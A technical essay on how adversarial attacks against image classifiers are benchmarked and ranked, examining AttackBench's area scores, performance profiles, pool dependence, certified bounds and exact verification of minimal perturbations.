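The counts for loss functions are harder to trust. Using only the correct class's score won 224 of 472 significant comparisons, cross-entropy won 161 and the Carlini-Wagner loss won 87. These add up to 472, so the difference of logits ratio never won. This may be partly because Sheatsley and colleagues had to change the ratio for data with only two classes. Its denominator normally uses the third-highest score, which doesn't exist with two classes, so they used the second-highest instead. For a correctly classified input, this makes the numerator and denominator identical. The ratio is then always 1 and its gradient is zero,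 which gives the attack no useful direction.

This flaw affects at least the phishing data, which have two classes, and a quarter of the 576 attacks use the loss. It may also have made the rankings on two-class and ten-class datasets less similar. On CIFAR-10, where the loss works as intended, it performed about as well as cross-entropy on the ordinary model. Scionis and colleagues later allocated some queries to it under each of the three norms for which they had an attack that used it.

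Adversarial training changed only 334 of the 1,690 effect sizes for attack components by ten percentage points or more, but some changes were large. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat the difference of logits ratio in 51% of comparisons on the ordinary model and 96% on the adversarially trained one. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy does well because adversarial training uses it both to fit the model and to generate adversarial examples with PGD. The ordinary models were also fitted with cross-entropy, so if this explanation is right, the PGD examples must account for most of the change.

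The component results have two general limits. The hypotheses overlap heavily because neighbouring values of θ reuse the same attack runs. The counts also mostly describe attackers who care about speed, since 60 of the 63 combinations of a norm and a θ penalize time. For a tester interested only in distance, only the three conditions with θ = 0 are relevant.

Second, the best attack may not use the option that wins most comparisons. When Sheatsley and colleagues ranked the MNIST attacks by the budget needed to bring accuracy below 1%, the top ℓ2 attack combined Momentum Best Start with the difference of logits ratio, although both had done poorly in the component tests. The two rankings use different measures, but the example also shows that components can work well together even if they do badly on average.

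The optimisers also rank differently in AttackBench, where Adam appears only occasionally among the leaders and APGD, from which Momentum Best Start comes, is near the top under three norms. The disagreement could come from using different models, counting run time against attacks, or implementing the optimisers differently. Whatever the cause, Adam's almost perfect record in 2022-23 is not a good reason to prefer it in a new attack.

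### Costs for other kinds of attack

Sheatsley and colleagues say that other kinds of data may need other measures of cost. For images, they suggest replacing the norm with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. The rest of the method could stay the same, because a robustness curve uses only one number per input.

Black-box attacks can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. For these attacks, the number of submissions often matters more than computing time, since the model's owner may charge for them or notice an unusual number. Scionis and colleagues write that such attacks could join their pool if someone generalised the query unit, but this would take some thought. One backward pass shows how a loss responds to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, while an attacker who estimated the same gradient by changing one value at a time would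 need more than 3,000 submissions. A cap of 1,000 queries is therefore generous for a white-box attack and very tight for this kind of black-box attack, so comparing the two under a shared cap would mainly measure the difference in access.

Attacks on language models are also hard to compare because changes to a text have no obvious counterpart to the ℓ2 norm. One could instead plot the share of test prompts on which the attack has not yet succeeded after each number of attempts. None of the pooled comparisons discussed here covers language models or ranks black-box attacks separately.

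A per-sample minimum would also need a new interpretation if it measured the number of attempts instead of distance. Suppose a pool contains 50 attacks, each with an independent 5% chance of success per attempt. Each needs 20 attempts on average, but there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds on its first try. The reference value would then be one attempt for most prompts, even though nobody could have known in advance which attack would succeed, and trying each one once would have taken 50 attempts. Distances don't have this problem, because an adversarial example found by luck is still valid. A fairer reference for attempts would use each attack's average over many repetitions, or count the attempts made with every attack tried.

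## When does an area score give a misleading ranking?

An area score averages an attack's results over a range of budgets and a whole test set, which can hide differences that matter to a tester. AttackBench's version can also mislead because the end of its budget range depends on the hardest input and on the attacks in the pool. A change in either can reverse the order of two attacks whose own results have not changed.

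### What counts as a stable attack

Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by area favours stable attacks, which perform steadily across the budget range. They argue that most popular white-box attacks are stable, and suggest that other kinds of attack may need a different measure.

Their own MNIST curves give this argument mixed support. Under ℓ∞, PGD, BIM and two versions of APGD follow almost the same line, and the version of APGD that uses the difference of logits ratio pulls slightly ahead only above a normalised budget of 0.2. Under ℓ2, DeepFool and FAB do very well at tiny budgets but never break the last few inputs. Area penalises this instability only lightly. If an attack leaves 1% of the inputs unbroken over a normalised range from 0 to 1, those inputs add at most 0.01 to its area. Area penalises an attack much more if it quickly breaks half the inputs and then stalls.

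An attack can also give different results on repeated runs, usually because it starts from random points. Sheatsley and colleagues used medians, which limit the effect of one unusual run but don't show how often an attack does badly. Suppose one attack has an area of 1 in six runs out of ten and 5 in the other four, while a rival always has an area of 1.2. The first attack has the lower median, but its mean area is 2.6. A tester who plans to run an attack only once might well prefer the rival. AttackBench's tables list a single score for each implementation and model and don't show the spread between runs.

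Finally, an attack can return a larger perturbation than the best one it found. For example, it might reach a size of 0.5 after 300 iterations, keep searching, and end at 0.8. AttackBench keeps the best result, so it scores the attack on 0.5. This is a sensible way to judge the search itself, but someone who runs the same code without AttackBench's wrapper may get the larger perturbation. The benchmark's result files record both distances, so Cinà and colleagues could also publish the difference for each implementation.

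### Early success or steady success?

Medians and best-result tracking don't account for steadiness across budgets, which the area partly measures. A constructed example with four inputs shows how much the ranking depends on the range of budgets. Attack S needs perturbations of size 1, 1, 20 and 20, while attack T needs 3 on every input.

| | S | T | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 1, 1, 20, 20 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
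| Area over budgets 0 to 10 | 5.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gap to the reference, 0 to 10 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Area over budgets 0 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AttackBench score (cut-off 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Over budgets from 0 to 10, T scores much better than S because S leaves half the inputs unbroken for most of the range. AttackBench stops at 3, the largest reference distance, and ranks S first. S gets a perfect score even though it needs a distance of 20 on two inputs where T needs 3, while T gets zero because it succeeds only at the cut-off. S has the smaller area whenever the range ends between 1 and 5, and T does whenever it ends beyond 5.

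Both orders are correct. An attacker with a budget of 2 should use S, and one with a budget of 4 should use T. A tester who wants the whole robustness curve should run both attacks and keep the smaller perturbation for each input. Scores of 1 for S and 0 for T do not mean that S is the stronger attack in general.

An area score can even rank an attack first when another attack does at least as well at every budget. Suppose attack U needs budgets of 2, 2, 3.5 and 3.5 to break the four inputs. S breaks at least as many inputs as U at budgets below 3, and T does from 3 onwards, so someone who knows the budget never needs U. Yet over budgets from 0 to 10, U ranks first because its gap to the reference is 0.75, compared with 1 for T and 3.5 for S. This ranking is useful if the tester can run only one attack and doesn't know which budgets will matter, but it's a poor reason to call U the strongest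 of the three.

AttackBench's results suggest that its cut-off can favour attacks that fail more often. With perturbations of any size allowed, the Art library's version of EAD fools the models on 85.2% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1, while the fast gradient method, which takes a single step along the gradient, fools them on 97.7%. Yet EAD scores 53.3 and the fast gradient method only 28, probably because many of the single-step attack's perturbations are so large that they earn little or no credit. A success beyond the cut-off counts the same as a failure, so a high area score doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed on every input, even with no limit on perturbation size.

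### Adding one attack to the pool

In the earlier example, attack A needs distances of 1, 5 and 6 on the three inputs, and attack B needs 3, 2 and 6. With only these two in the pool, the cut-off is 6 and B leads by 0.778 to 0.667. We now add a constructed attack C, which needs 9, 9 and 3. C is much worse than A and B on the first two inputs but halves the best known distance for the third.

The reference distances change from 1, 2 and 6 to 1, 2 and 3, so the cut-off falls from 6 to 3. An attack now saves budget only on inputs that it breaks with perturbations smaller than 3:

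| | Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on input 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Saving on input 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Saving on input 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

A's score happens to stay the same, but B's drops by more than half, so A is now ahead. B's perturbation of size 3 for the first input was worth half the old cut-off and is now worth nothing. C caused this reversal by finding the best perturbation for the third input, which no other attack found, but its own score is 0.

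The order changes only because the range is shorter. If the range still ended at 6, the stricter reference would give scores of 0.5 for A, 0.583 for B and 0.25 for C, so B would stay ahead of A.

Scionis and colleagues deal with pool dependence by fixing and releasing their reference pool, so that researchers can score new defences against it. This makes results from different papers comparable, but the ranking still depends on which attacks are in the pool. If the fixed pool contained only A and B, B would always rank higher, but including C would reverse their order. Anyone who publishes an area ranking should therefore list the attacks in the pool, including the ones that did badly.

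### One hard input

The cut-off is also sensitive to the test set, because it equals the largest reference distance. Suppose the reference needs a distance of 1 on half of 100 test inputs and 2 on the other half, so the cut-off is 2. An attack that always needs twice the reference distance has distances of 2 and 4, so it never succeeds below the cut-off and scores 0.

Adding one input where the reference needs a distance of 20 and the attack needs 40 raises the cut-off to 20. The reference is then 19 below the cut-off on each of the first 50 inputs and 18 below on each of the next 50, for a total of 1,850. The attack is 18 and 16 below, for a total of 1,700. Its score is 1,700/1,850, or 0.919, although it still needs twice the reference distance on every input.

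The size of the hard input's reference distance determines how good the attack looks:

| Reference distance of the added input | Attack's score |
|---|---|
| No input added | 0 |
| 4 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 0.769 |
| 20 | 0.919 |
| 100 | 0.985 |

The attack doesn't find a smaller perturbation on the added input, so the higher score comes entirely from the longer range. As the range grows, perturbations of size 2 and 4 become smaller relative to the box, and the difference between 1 and 2 barely affects the score. An attack can therefore score 0.98 even if its perturbations are always twice as large as necessary. Two attacks that score 0.98 and 0.99 may also differ a lot in the perturbations they find.

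A hard input can change the ranking as well as the scores, even when both attacks perform identically on it. If the example of S and T had a fifth input on which both attacks needed 10, the cut-off would rise from 3 to 10. S's score would fall from 1 to 0.563 and T's would rise from 0 to 0.875, reversing their ranking.

It also affects averages over several models. In the 100-input example, a difference of 0.1 between two attacks' areas changes the optimality score by 0.2, but by only about 0.005 when the extra input is included. A model with one exceptionally hard image has almost no influence on the ranking by global optimality, because every reasonable attack scores close to 1 on that model.

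The cut-off is the budget that reduces the reference's accuracy to zero, so it reintroduces some of the dependence on the hardest inputs that made the old threshold ranking of attacks unreliable.

### Performance profiles

Researchers who compare optimisation software have long faced similar difficulties. They run many programs, called solvers, on a large set of test problems and need to summarise thousands of running times. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, Dolan and Moré point out that a few hard problems can dominate an average. They also object to both usual ways of handling failures. Dropping every problem that any solver failed on is unfair to the most reliable solvers, and counting a failure as a large penalty time requires a subjective choice of penalty.

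The cut-off ε0 in the area score is a penalty of this kind, because a failed input counts as a distance of ε0. AttackBench derives this value from a single input rather than having a researcher choose it.

Dolan and Moré propose dividing each solver's time on a problem by the best time that any solver achieved on it. The performance profile is the share of problems on which this ratio is no larger than some factor τ, plotted against τ. The same method works for attacks if we replace problems by inputs and times by distances:

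$$\pi_a(\tau) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{d_a(x)}{d^*(x)} \le \tau\right]$$

The sum runs over the *n* inputs that the model classifies correctly, because the ratio is undefined for inputs with a reference distance of zero. At τ = 1, the profile gives the share of inputs on which the attack matches the reference, and at τ = 2, the share on which it needs at most twice the reference distance. For very large τ, the profile levels off at the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds at any distance. A better attack has a higher profile but a lower robustness curve.

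In the example with one hard input, the attack's ratio is 2 on every input, so its profile is 0% for τ below 2 and 100% from 2 onwards, with or without the extra input. Dolan and Moré prove that changing the results on one of *n* problems moves a profile by at most 1/*n* at any point. They also prove that if no ratio changes by more than ε, the area between the old and new profiles is at most ε. An area score with a data-dependent cut-off has no comparable bound on the effect of a single input.

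The profile also shows trade-offs that a single score would hide. Dolan and Moré tested four solvers on versions of eleven optimal control and parameter estimation problems. LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of them, so someone who only counted wins would choose it. But SNOPT solved over 90% of the problems given enough time, and MINOS was the best choice for solving three quarters of them as efficiently as possible. The best solver depends on how much delay the user will accept, just as the better of S and T depends on the perturbation budget.

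A drawback of ratios is that they don't reflect absolute size. An attack that needs a distance of 0.02 where the reference needs 0.01 gets the same ratio as one that needs 2 where the reference needs 1, although the first difference may be too small to matter. Inputs very close to the decision boundary can therefore produce very large ratios from tiny differences. The area score has the opposite bias, since a tenfold change in a tiny distance barely affects it.

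Performance profiles, a popular way to compare solvers, also depend on the pool of solvers being compared. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) recommends considering them for any such benchmark because they reflect both speed and success rate, and *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still counts them among the most widely adopted tools.

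### Removing the best solver

Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, found that removing one solver from a comparison can reverse the ranking of the others. They compared three solvers on 207 least-squares problems. ma97 was the fastest on 59% of the problems, while mi35 had the lowest profile for factors up to 5 and looked like the worst of the three. When they removed ma97 and redrew the profiles, mi35 was better than the remaining solver, diag, for all factors up to 10.

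They reproduce the effect with five artificial problems. Smaller numbers are better, and the solvers are renamed X, Y and Z:

| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

When all three solvers are compared, Y is within a factor of 2 of the best result on two problems and Z on three, so Z looks better at that factor. When X is removed, Y is within a factor of 2 on all five problems and Z still on only three. X did so much better than both Y and Z on the last two problems that including it hid the large difference between them.

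If we treat the same numbers as attack distances, AttackBench's score also reverses the order when X leaves, but in the opposite direction:

| | Y | Z | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2, X in the pool | 40% | 60% | Z |
| Within a factor of 2, X removed | 100% | 60% | Y |
| AttackBench score, X in the pool | 0.325 | 0.250 | Y |
| AttackBench score, X removed | 0.769 | 0.926 | Z |
| Mean distance, budgets 0 to 20 | 3.34 | 9 | Y |

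The cut-off is 2 with X in the pool and 5 without it. Y needs exactly 5 on the last two problems, so without X, it gets no credit for doing better there than Z, which needs 20. Z then wins because of its results on the first and third problems. The last row uses a fixed range, so removing X doesn't change it.

Gould and Scott suggest drawing a series of profiles, removing the best solver each time until only two remain. In *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam (2018) consider this impractical for large pools, such as when each parameter setting counts as a separate solver. The 576 attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues recombined would be such a pool. Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam instead repeat the removal automatically and average the resulting profiles into one graph.

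They describe the averaged profile as unbiased, but it doesn't always correct a reversed ranking. Suppose X is the fastest on 51 of 100 problems, Y on 48 and Z on one, and Z beats Y on all 51 of X's problems. Without X, Z beats Y by 52 to 48. The averaged profile still gives Y a 48% share of wins and Z only 26.5%, the mean of Z's 1% with X included and 52% without X. Their proof that the method corrects such reversals assumes that X has at least twice as many wins as Y, which isn't true here. If a tester mainly wants to know whether Y is better than Z, comparing the two directly is simpler and safer.

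### Other ways to summarise the results

Researchers can solve the most serious problem with the area score by fixing the end of the budget range before they see the results. A new attack or a hard input then can't change the range, and the order of two attacks on a single model depends only on their own distances.

But the choice of range still matters, as S and T show. There are some natural limits. Under ℓ∞, for example, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so the range should end well before that. It's harder to find one range that suits several models. If the range goes up to 10 and an attack breaks every input to a weak model by 0.5, the attack will score at least 0.95 on that model, even if much smaller perturbations would have worked. Researchers could fix a separate range for each model, for instance from an earlier reference, and keep it when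 the pool changes.

A more flexible option is to give each budget a weight *w*(ε) and compute a weighted gap:

$$G_a^w = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} w(\varepsilon)\left(\rho_a(\varepsilon) - \rho_*(\varepsilon)\right) d\varepsilon$$

Weighting all budgets equally gives the ordinary area, and putting all the weight on one budget gives the difference in accuracy at that budget. Scionis and colleagues point out that the area under a defence's curve doesn't show whether the defence is stronger against small or large perturbations. They advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose, and weights would make this choice explicit.

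Such weights might decide the order of two attacks in AttackBench. On the CIFAR-10 model that used adversarial training with extra generated data, FMN and VFGA have almost identical ℓ0 scores of 78.4 and 78.2, but FMN breaks all the images and VFGA breaks only 88.8%. VFGA must have made up for its failures at other budgets, so the two curves can't have the same shape. A tester who cares about small budgets might choose differently from one who cares about the hardest images.

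The weight 1/ε is particularly useful because it connects areas with ratios. If the attack breaks every input and the range is long enough to include all its distances, the weighted gap over the initially correct inputs becomes

$$\int_0^{\infty} \frac{\rho_a(\varepsilon) - \rho_*(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n} \sum_x \ln \frac{d_a(x)}{d^*(x)}$$

This is the average logarithm of the ratios in the performance profile. Undoing the logarithm gives a typical overshoot factor, which is 2 for the attack that always needs twice the reference distance. The reference cancels when we compare two attacks on one model, so a new attack can't change their order. We still have to assign failures a maximum distance, because a single infinite distance would make the average infinite.

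Unlike an area score, the largest vertical gap between an attack's curve and the reference curve measures how much the attack could overstate the model's accuracy at the worst budget. One extra input barely affects it, but it doesn't measure how wide a range of budgets the gap covers. For example, S and T both have a largest gap of 50 percentage points, though T's covers budgets from 1 to 3 and S's covers budgets from 3 to 20.

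An even simpler score is the share of inputs on which an attack matches the reference. This is the performance profile at τ = 1, so it needs neither a range nor weights. But it treats a 0.1% miss the same as a miss by a factor of ten. Allowing a small tolerance, such as 1% above the reference distance, would avoid penalising differences that hardly matter.

None of these measures shows what the pool would lose without a particular attack. We can measure this marginal contribution by removing the attack and seeing how much the reference distances increase. In the constructed example, removing A raises the first input's reference distance from 1 to 3, removing B raises the second's from 2 to 5, and removing C raises the third's from 3 to 6.

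The following table shows how the measures rate A, B and C. For the overshoot factor and the largest gap, lower values are better.

| Measure | Pool of A and B | Pool of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| AttackBench score | A 0.667, B 0.778 | A 0.667, B 0.333, C 0 |
| Score with the range fixed at 0 to 6 | A 0.667, B 0.778 | A 0.5, B 0.583, C 0.25 |
| Typical overshoot factor | A 1.36, B 1.44 | A 1.71, B 1.82, C 3.43 |
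| Largest vertical gap | A 1/3, B 1/3 | A 2/3, B 1/3, C 2/3 |
| Share of inputs matched | A 2/3, B 2/3 | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 |
| Total extra distance without the attack | A 2, B 3 | A 2, B 3, C 3 |

C has the lowest AttackBench score and A the highest, but C's marginal contribution equals B's and exceeds A's. A tester who already runs A and B should add C, even though C would be a poor choice as the only attack.

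Marginal contribution can also mislead, because it undervalues duplicates. If the pool contained two identical copies of B, removing either one would change nothing, so both would score zero. Marginal contribution is therefore useful for deciding which attack to add or remove next, but not for ranking attacks by strength.

Scionis and colleagues use a similar quantity, the gain in optimality per additional query, to decide which attacks to run together. They measure the gain with the area score, so it also depends on the cut-off. In the example, A and B together score 1 even with C in the reference pool, because the input that sets the cut-off can't add to any attack's score. By this measure C adds nothing, even though it halves the distance for the third input. On a real test set this affects only the hardest input or inputs, so it's a small problem unless the tester cares about those.

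### How certain is the order?

A test set is only a sample, so two attacks with similar scores might change places on other images. To estimate how likely this is, the tester can draw a new test set of the same size from the existing inputs, with replacement, then recompute the reference, the cut-off and every score. Repeating this perhaps a thousand times shows how much each score varies and how often one attack ranks above another. Both attacks should use the same drawn inputs each time, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The stored distances are enough for these calculations, so the tester doesn't need to run the attacks again.

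Resampling would expose the problem with the hard input. A random draw of 101 inputs with replacement leaves out any particular one about 37% of the time. In those draws, the attack that always needs twice the reference distance would score 0, and in the rest it would score around 0.92. No draw would score near the average of about 0.58. A tester who saw two separate clusters of scores would know that the cut-off depended on a single image.

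The same method can check the pool by leaving out one attack at a time and recomputing the ranking. This would show that B leads A only when C is absent. With 102 implementations, the check takes 102 recalculations, which need little compute compared with running the attacks.

The choice of models may add more uncertainty than the choice of images, since AttackBench has 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 but only five models. Under ℓ0, FMN leads VFGA by 5.1 points in global optimality, but by only 1.2 points when the undefended model is excluded. More images wouldn't make that lead more reliable, because it depends on which models are averaged.

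## How close is the reference to the smallest possible perturbation?

An attack that scores 1 has matched the whole pool, but the smallest perturbation that would fool the model may be smaller than any the pool found. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that optimality is by definition relative to a predefined pool. The size of this gap matters because researchers also use the reference curve to estimate how robust a model is.

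### Bounds from above and below

Because attacks can only overestimate distances, the reference distance *d\*(x)* is an upper bound on the true minimum. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation up to some size *r(x)* changes the model's answer. If *d*min*(x)* is the true minimum, then

$$r(x) \le d_{\min}(x) \le d^*(x)$$

Interval bound propagation is one way to get a certificate. It takes the range of values each pixel can have within the budget and computes, layer by layer, the range of possible scores for each class. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, points out that these guarantees don't depend on the attack, but that such methods restrict how the model is trained and built. Randomised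 smoothing, the main alternative, gives guarantees that hold only with high probability and apply to a modified classifier that votes over many noisy copies of the input.

Take the earlier example, in which attacks A and B give reference distances of 1, 2 and 6 for three inputs, and add constructed certificates and true minima:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified lower bound | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
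| True minimum (normally unknown) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Reference distance | 1 | 2 | 6 |

At a budget of 4, the pool breaks two inputs, so the reference gives an accuracy of one third. The certificates guarantee nothing at that budget. A tester with only these bounds can conclude that the accuracy is between zero and one third, but can't tell that it is actually zero.

Certificates can also put a floor under an attack's score. If we keep the range of budgets fixed at ε0, an attack's score against the true minimum lies between two values that we can compute:

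$$\frac{\sum_{x \in C} \max\left(\varepsilon_0 - d_a(x),\, 0\right)}{\sum_{x \in C} \left(\varepsilon_0 - r(x)\right)} \;\le\; \xi_a^{\text{true}} \;\le\; \xi_a$$

With ε0 = 6, attack B saves 7 units of budget and the reference saves 9, so B scores 0.778. An attack that reached the certified bounds would save 14.5, so B's true score is at least 0.48. An attack that reached the true minima would save 12.5, so B's true score is 0.56. The reference attack scores 1 by construction, but would score 0.72 against these minima.

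The bracket is often wide because the certificates are weak. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared certified bounds with exact minima on small MNIST networks. Under ℓ∞, the best certified bound was less than half the true minimum, so a network that withstands every perturbation up to 0.1 might be certifiable only up to 0.05. A large gap between the certificate and the reference is therefore weak evidence that the attacks are poor.

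The bounds can also nearly meet. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) certified that at most 12% of inputs to each of two networks could be vulnerable at a budget of 0.1. PGD broke 12% of inputs on one network and 10% on the other. To the nearest percent, this leaves no inputs undecided on the first network and 2% undecided on the second.

### How exact verification works

Exact verification finds the true minimum instead of only bounding it. It works on networks made of linear steps and simple switches, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(*z*, 0) for an input *z*. Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear and the smallest perturbation is easy to find. The problem is difficult because the perturbation can change which ReLUs are on.

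Tjeng and colleagues first work out a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each ReLU's input, given the allowed perturbations. If *u* ≤ 0 the unit is always off, and if *l* ≥ 0 it is always on. Only the remaining, unstable units need a yes-or-no variable *a*, which enters through these constraints:

$$y \ge z, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting *a* = 0 forces the output *y* to be 0, and setting *a* = 1 forces it to equal *z*. The result is a mixed-integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem with good solvers. The solver can minimise the perturbation's size directly and prove that no smaller perturbation works.

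Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found the minimum with Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. They started from the distance that CW had found, ran Reluplex at half that distance, and continued with a binary search until the remaining interval was narrower than 0.001. From a starting distance of 0.042, this takes about six runs, each of which may take a long time.

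Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. A solver can rule out most of these without checking each one, but no known method avoids the growth in general. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed example is easy to check, but in the worst case the time needed to find one or rule one out probably grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes the same choice between approximate bounds and a complete check that requires more computation.

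Verification time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained to be certifiable had about 121 unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the one with ordinary adversarial training had 546 and took 136 seconds. Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of images, but that network had also been trained for certification and classified just 27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Exact verification is therefore most practical for models that are small or trained to be easy to verify. The undefended CIFAR-10 model in AttackBench is a WideResNet-28-10 with roughly 36 million parameters.

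### Measured gaps on small networks

Carlini and colleagues tested the CW attack on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, and on an adversarially trained version. They took ten images and tried to get each classified as each of the nine wrong classes, giving 90 searches per network and norm. Under ℓ∞, the true minimum distance was on average about 12% smaller than CW's distance on both networks. In many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller, so CW's distance was 43% to 67% larger than the minimum.

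These averages leave out the searches that Reluplex couldn't finish. It completed 38 of the 90 on the ordinary network under ℓ∞, and only 6 under ℓ1.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how many vulnerable images PGD missed at a fixed budget. The four MNIST networks below share an architecture, and each was trained to withstand the budget in its row. The last column is calculated from the published error rates and leaves out images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

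| ℓ∞ budget | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At the largest budget, PGD failed to break over two fifths of the images that could be broken within it. In most of these cases, the smallest adversarial perturbation was only slightly below the budget, so a small overshoot made the attack fail. If many images have their minimum close to a given budget, perturbations that are a few per cent too large can therefore considerably distort the accuracy measured there.

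Both studies tested a single attack, so they are weak evidence about a pool of attacks. Marro and Lombardi tested the per-sample minimum most directly. They ran seven attacks (BIM, BB, CW, DeepFool, the fast gradient method, PGD and random noise) on over 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and took the smallest distance for each image. They also computed the exact ℓ∞ minimum with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' program. They did this for three architectures per dataset, each trained in three ways. The networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters, and the whole project took about 45,000 core-hours.

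The pool's distances averaged 4.09% above the true minimum on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. On 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, the difference was less than one step of pixel brightness. On MNIST, the pool came closer to the minimum than the best single attack, which overshot by about 11%.

The result is less reassuring for larger models. For all six architectures, the gap was larger on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, and in the worst case it reached 8.76%. The error may therefore be largest for defended models, where reference attacks matter most. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak classifiers, with at most 56% accuracy.

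Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which MIPVerify couldn't prove a minimum. These made up 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images on average, but 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. Images that are hard to verify may also be hard to attack, in which case the true average gap would be larger than the published one.

Where exact distances are available, they can also be used to correct the pool's estimates. The pool's distance and the true minimum were almost perfectly proportional, with an average *R*² above 0.99. Marro and Lombardi used part of the data to fit a correction intended to put the true minimum below the corrected distance for only 1% of images. On the remaining data, this happened for about 1% of images in nearly every setting. But the correction has to be fitted to exact distances from the same model, and these aren't available for large models. Marro and Lombardi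 also warn that the results may not carry over to other defences.

*E-Globe* (2026) fixes the budget and looks for the smallest margin between the correct class's score and a wrong one. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, PGD's estimate of this margin was often off by more than 0.2, while E-Globe's own estimate was within 0.005, so PGD often doesn't find the worst point inside the budget. These results don't measure how much a pool overestimates the distance to the nearest error, because an attack can find a misclassified point close to the image without finding the worst one.

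### When the whole pool fails together

Pooling works if one attack succeeds where another fails. This is less likely if all the attacks rely on the same information, and every attack in AttackBench's pool relies on gradients.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Larger changes can still fool the model, but none of the attacks can use the gradient to find them, so the smallest distance that any attack finds may be far above the minimum.

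The optimality score can't show how far the reference is from the smallest possible perturbation, because it stays the same when every distance grows by the same factor. If a defence distorts the gradients so that every attack in the pool finds perturbations ten times as large as before, while the true minima stay the same, the model looks ten times as robust and the scores don't change.

A ranking of defences can be affected even more. Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbation for one model has a distance of 1 on every input, and the pool finds it. For a second model the smallest distance is only 0.5, but its gradients are masked so well that the pool finds 2. The second model then defines the reference defence and gets a Defense Optimality Index of 1, while the first model gets 0.5. With the true distances, the two values would be swapped.

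Attacks can fail on the same image even without a defence. Carlini and colleagues found that when CW did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for other targets too. On the adversarially trained network, the true minima for an image of a 9 were between 21% and 47% smaller than CW's distances. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example for most targets. Starting from random points did not help much, but after a small step towards the known minimum, gradient descent reached it. The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* gets much of its variety from different targets and random starting points, so the extra runs may fail in the same way.

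AttackBench's results for the model with obscured gradients show how hard it is to tell from scores alone whether the reference is close to the smallest possible perturbation. The ℓ0 version of PGD scores 91.0 on that model and 51.0 on the undefended one. Perhaps the obscured gradients hindered the stronger attacks so much that a weak one could almost match them. But ℓ0 PGD also scores 86.9 on the model with a certified defence, so some models may be easy to attack by changing a few pixels.

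A tester therefore has to look at the attack runs themselves. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) is about debugging such runs, and one fault it identified is the habit of returning the last perturbation instead of the best. Other signs of trouble are:

- The gradient is zero for many inputs, or changes abruptly between almost identical ones.
- The loss barely falls during a run, or is still falling when the queries run out.
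- Some inputs survive even when the perturbation can be of any size.
- A method that doesn't use gradients, or an adversarial example made for another model, succeeds with a smaller perturbation than the pool found.

The last of these proves that the reference was too high, because it supplies a better upper bound. The others are only warnings, and their absence doesn't mean the reference is accurate. For example, CW ran normally on Carlini and colleagues' small network and still missed much closer adversarial examples.

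### Attacks adapted to a defence

Researchers usually choose a general pool of attacks before they see the defence, so a defence can interfere with something that every attack in the pool depends on. An adapted attack is designed around how the defence works. Against the rounding defence, for example, a tester could compute gradients as if the rounding step weren't there, and then check each candidate on the real model. This gives the search a usable direction again, and any candidate that fools the real model is a valid adversarial example.

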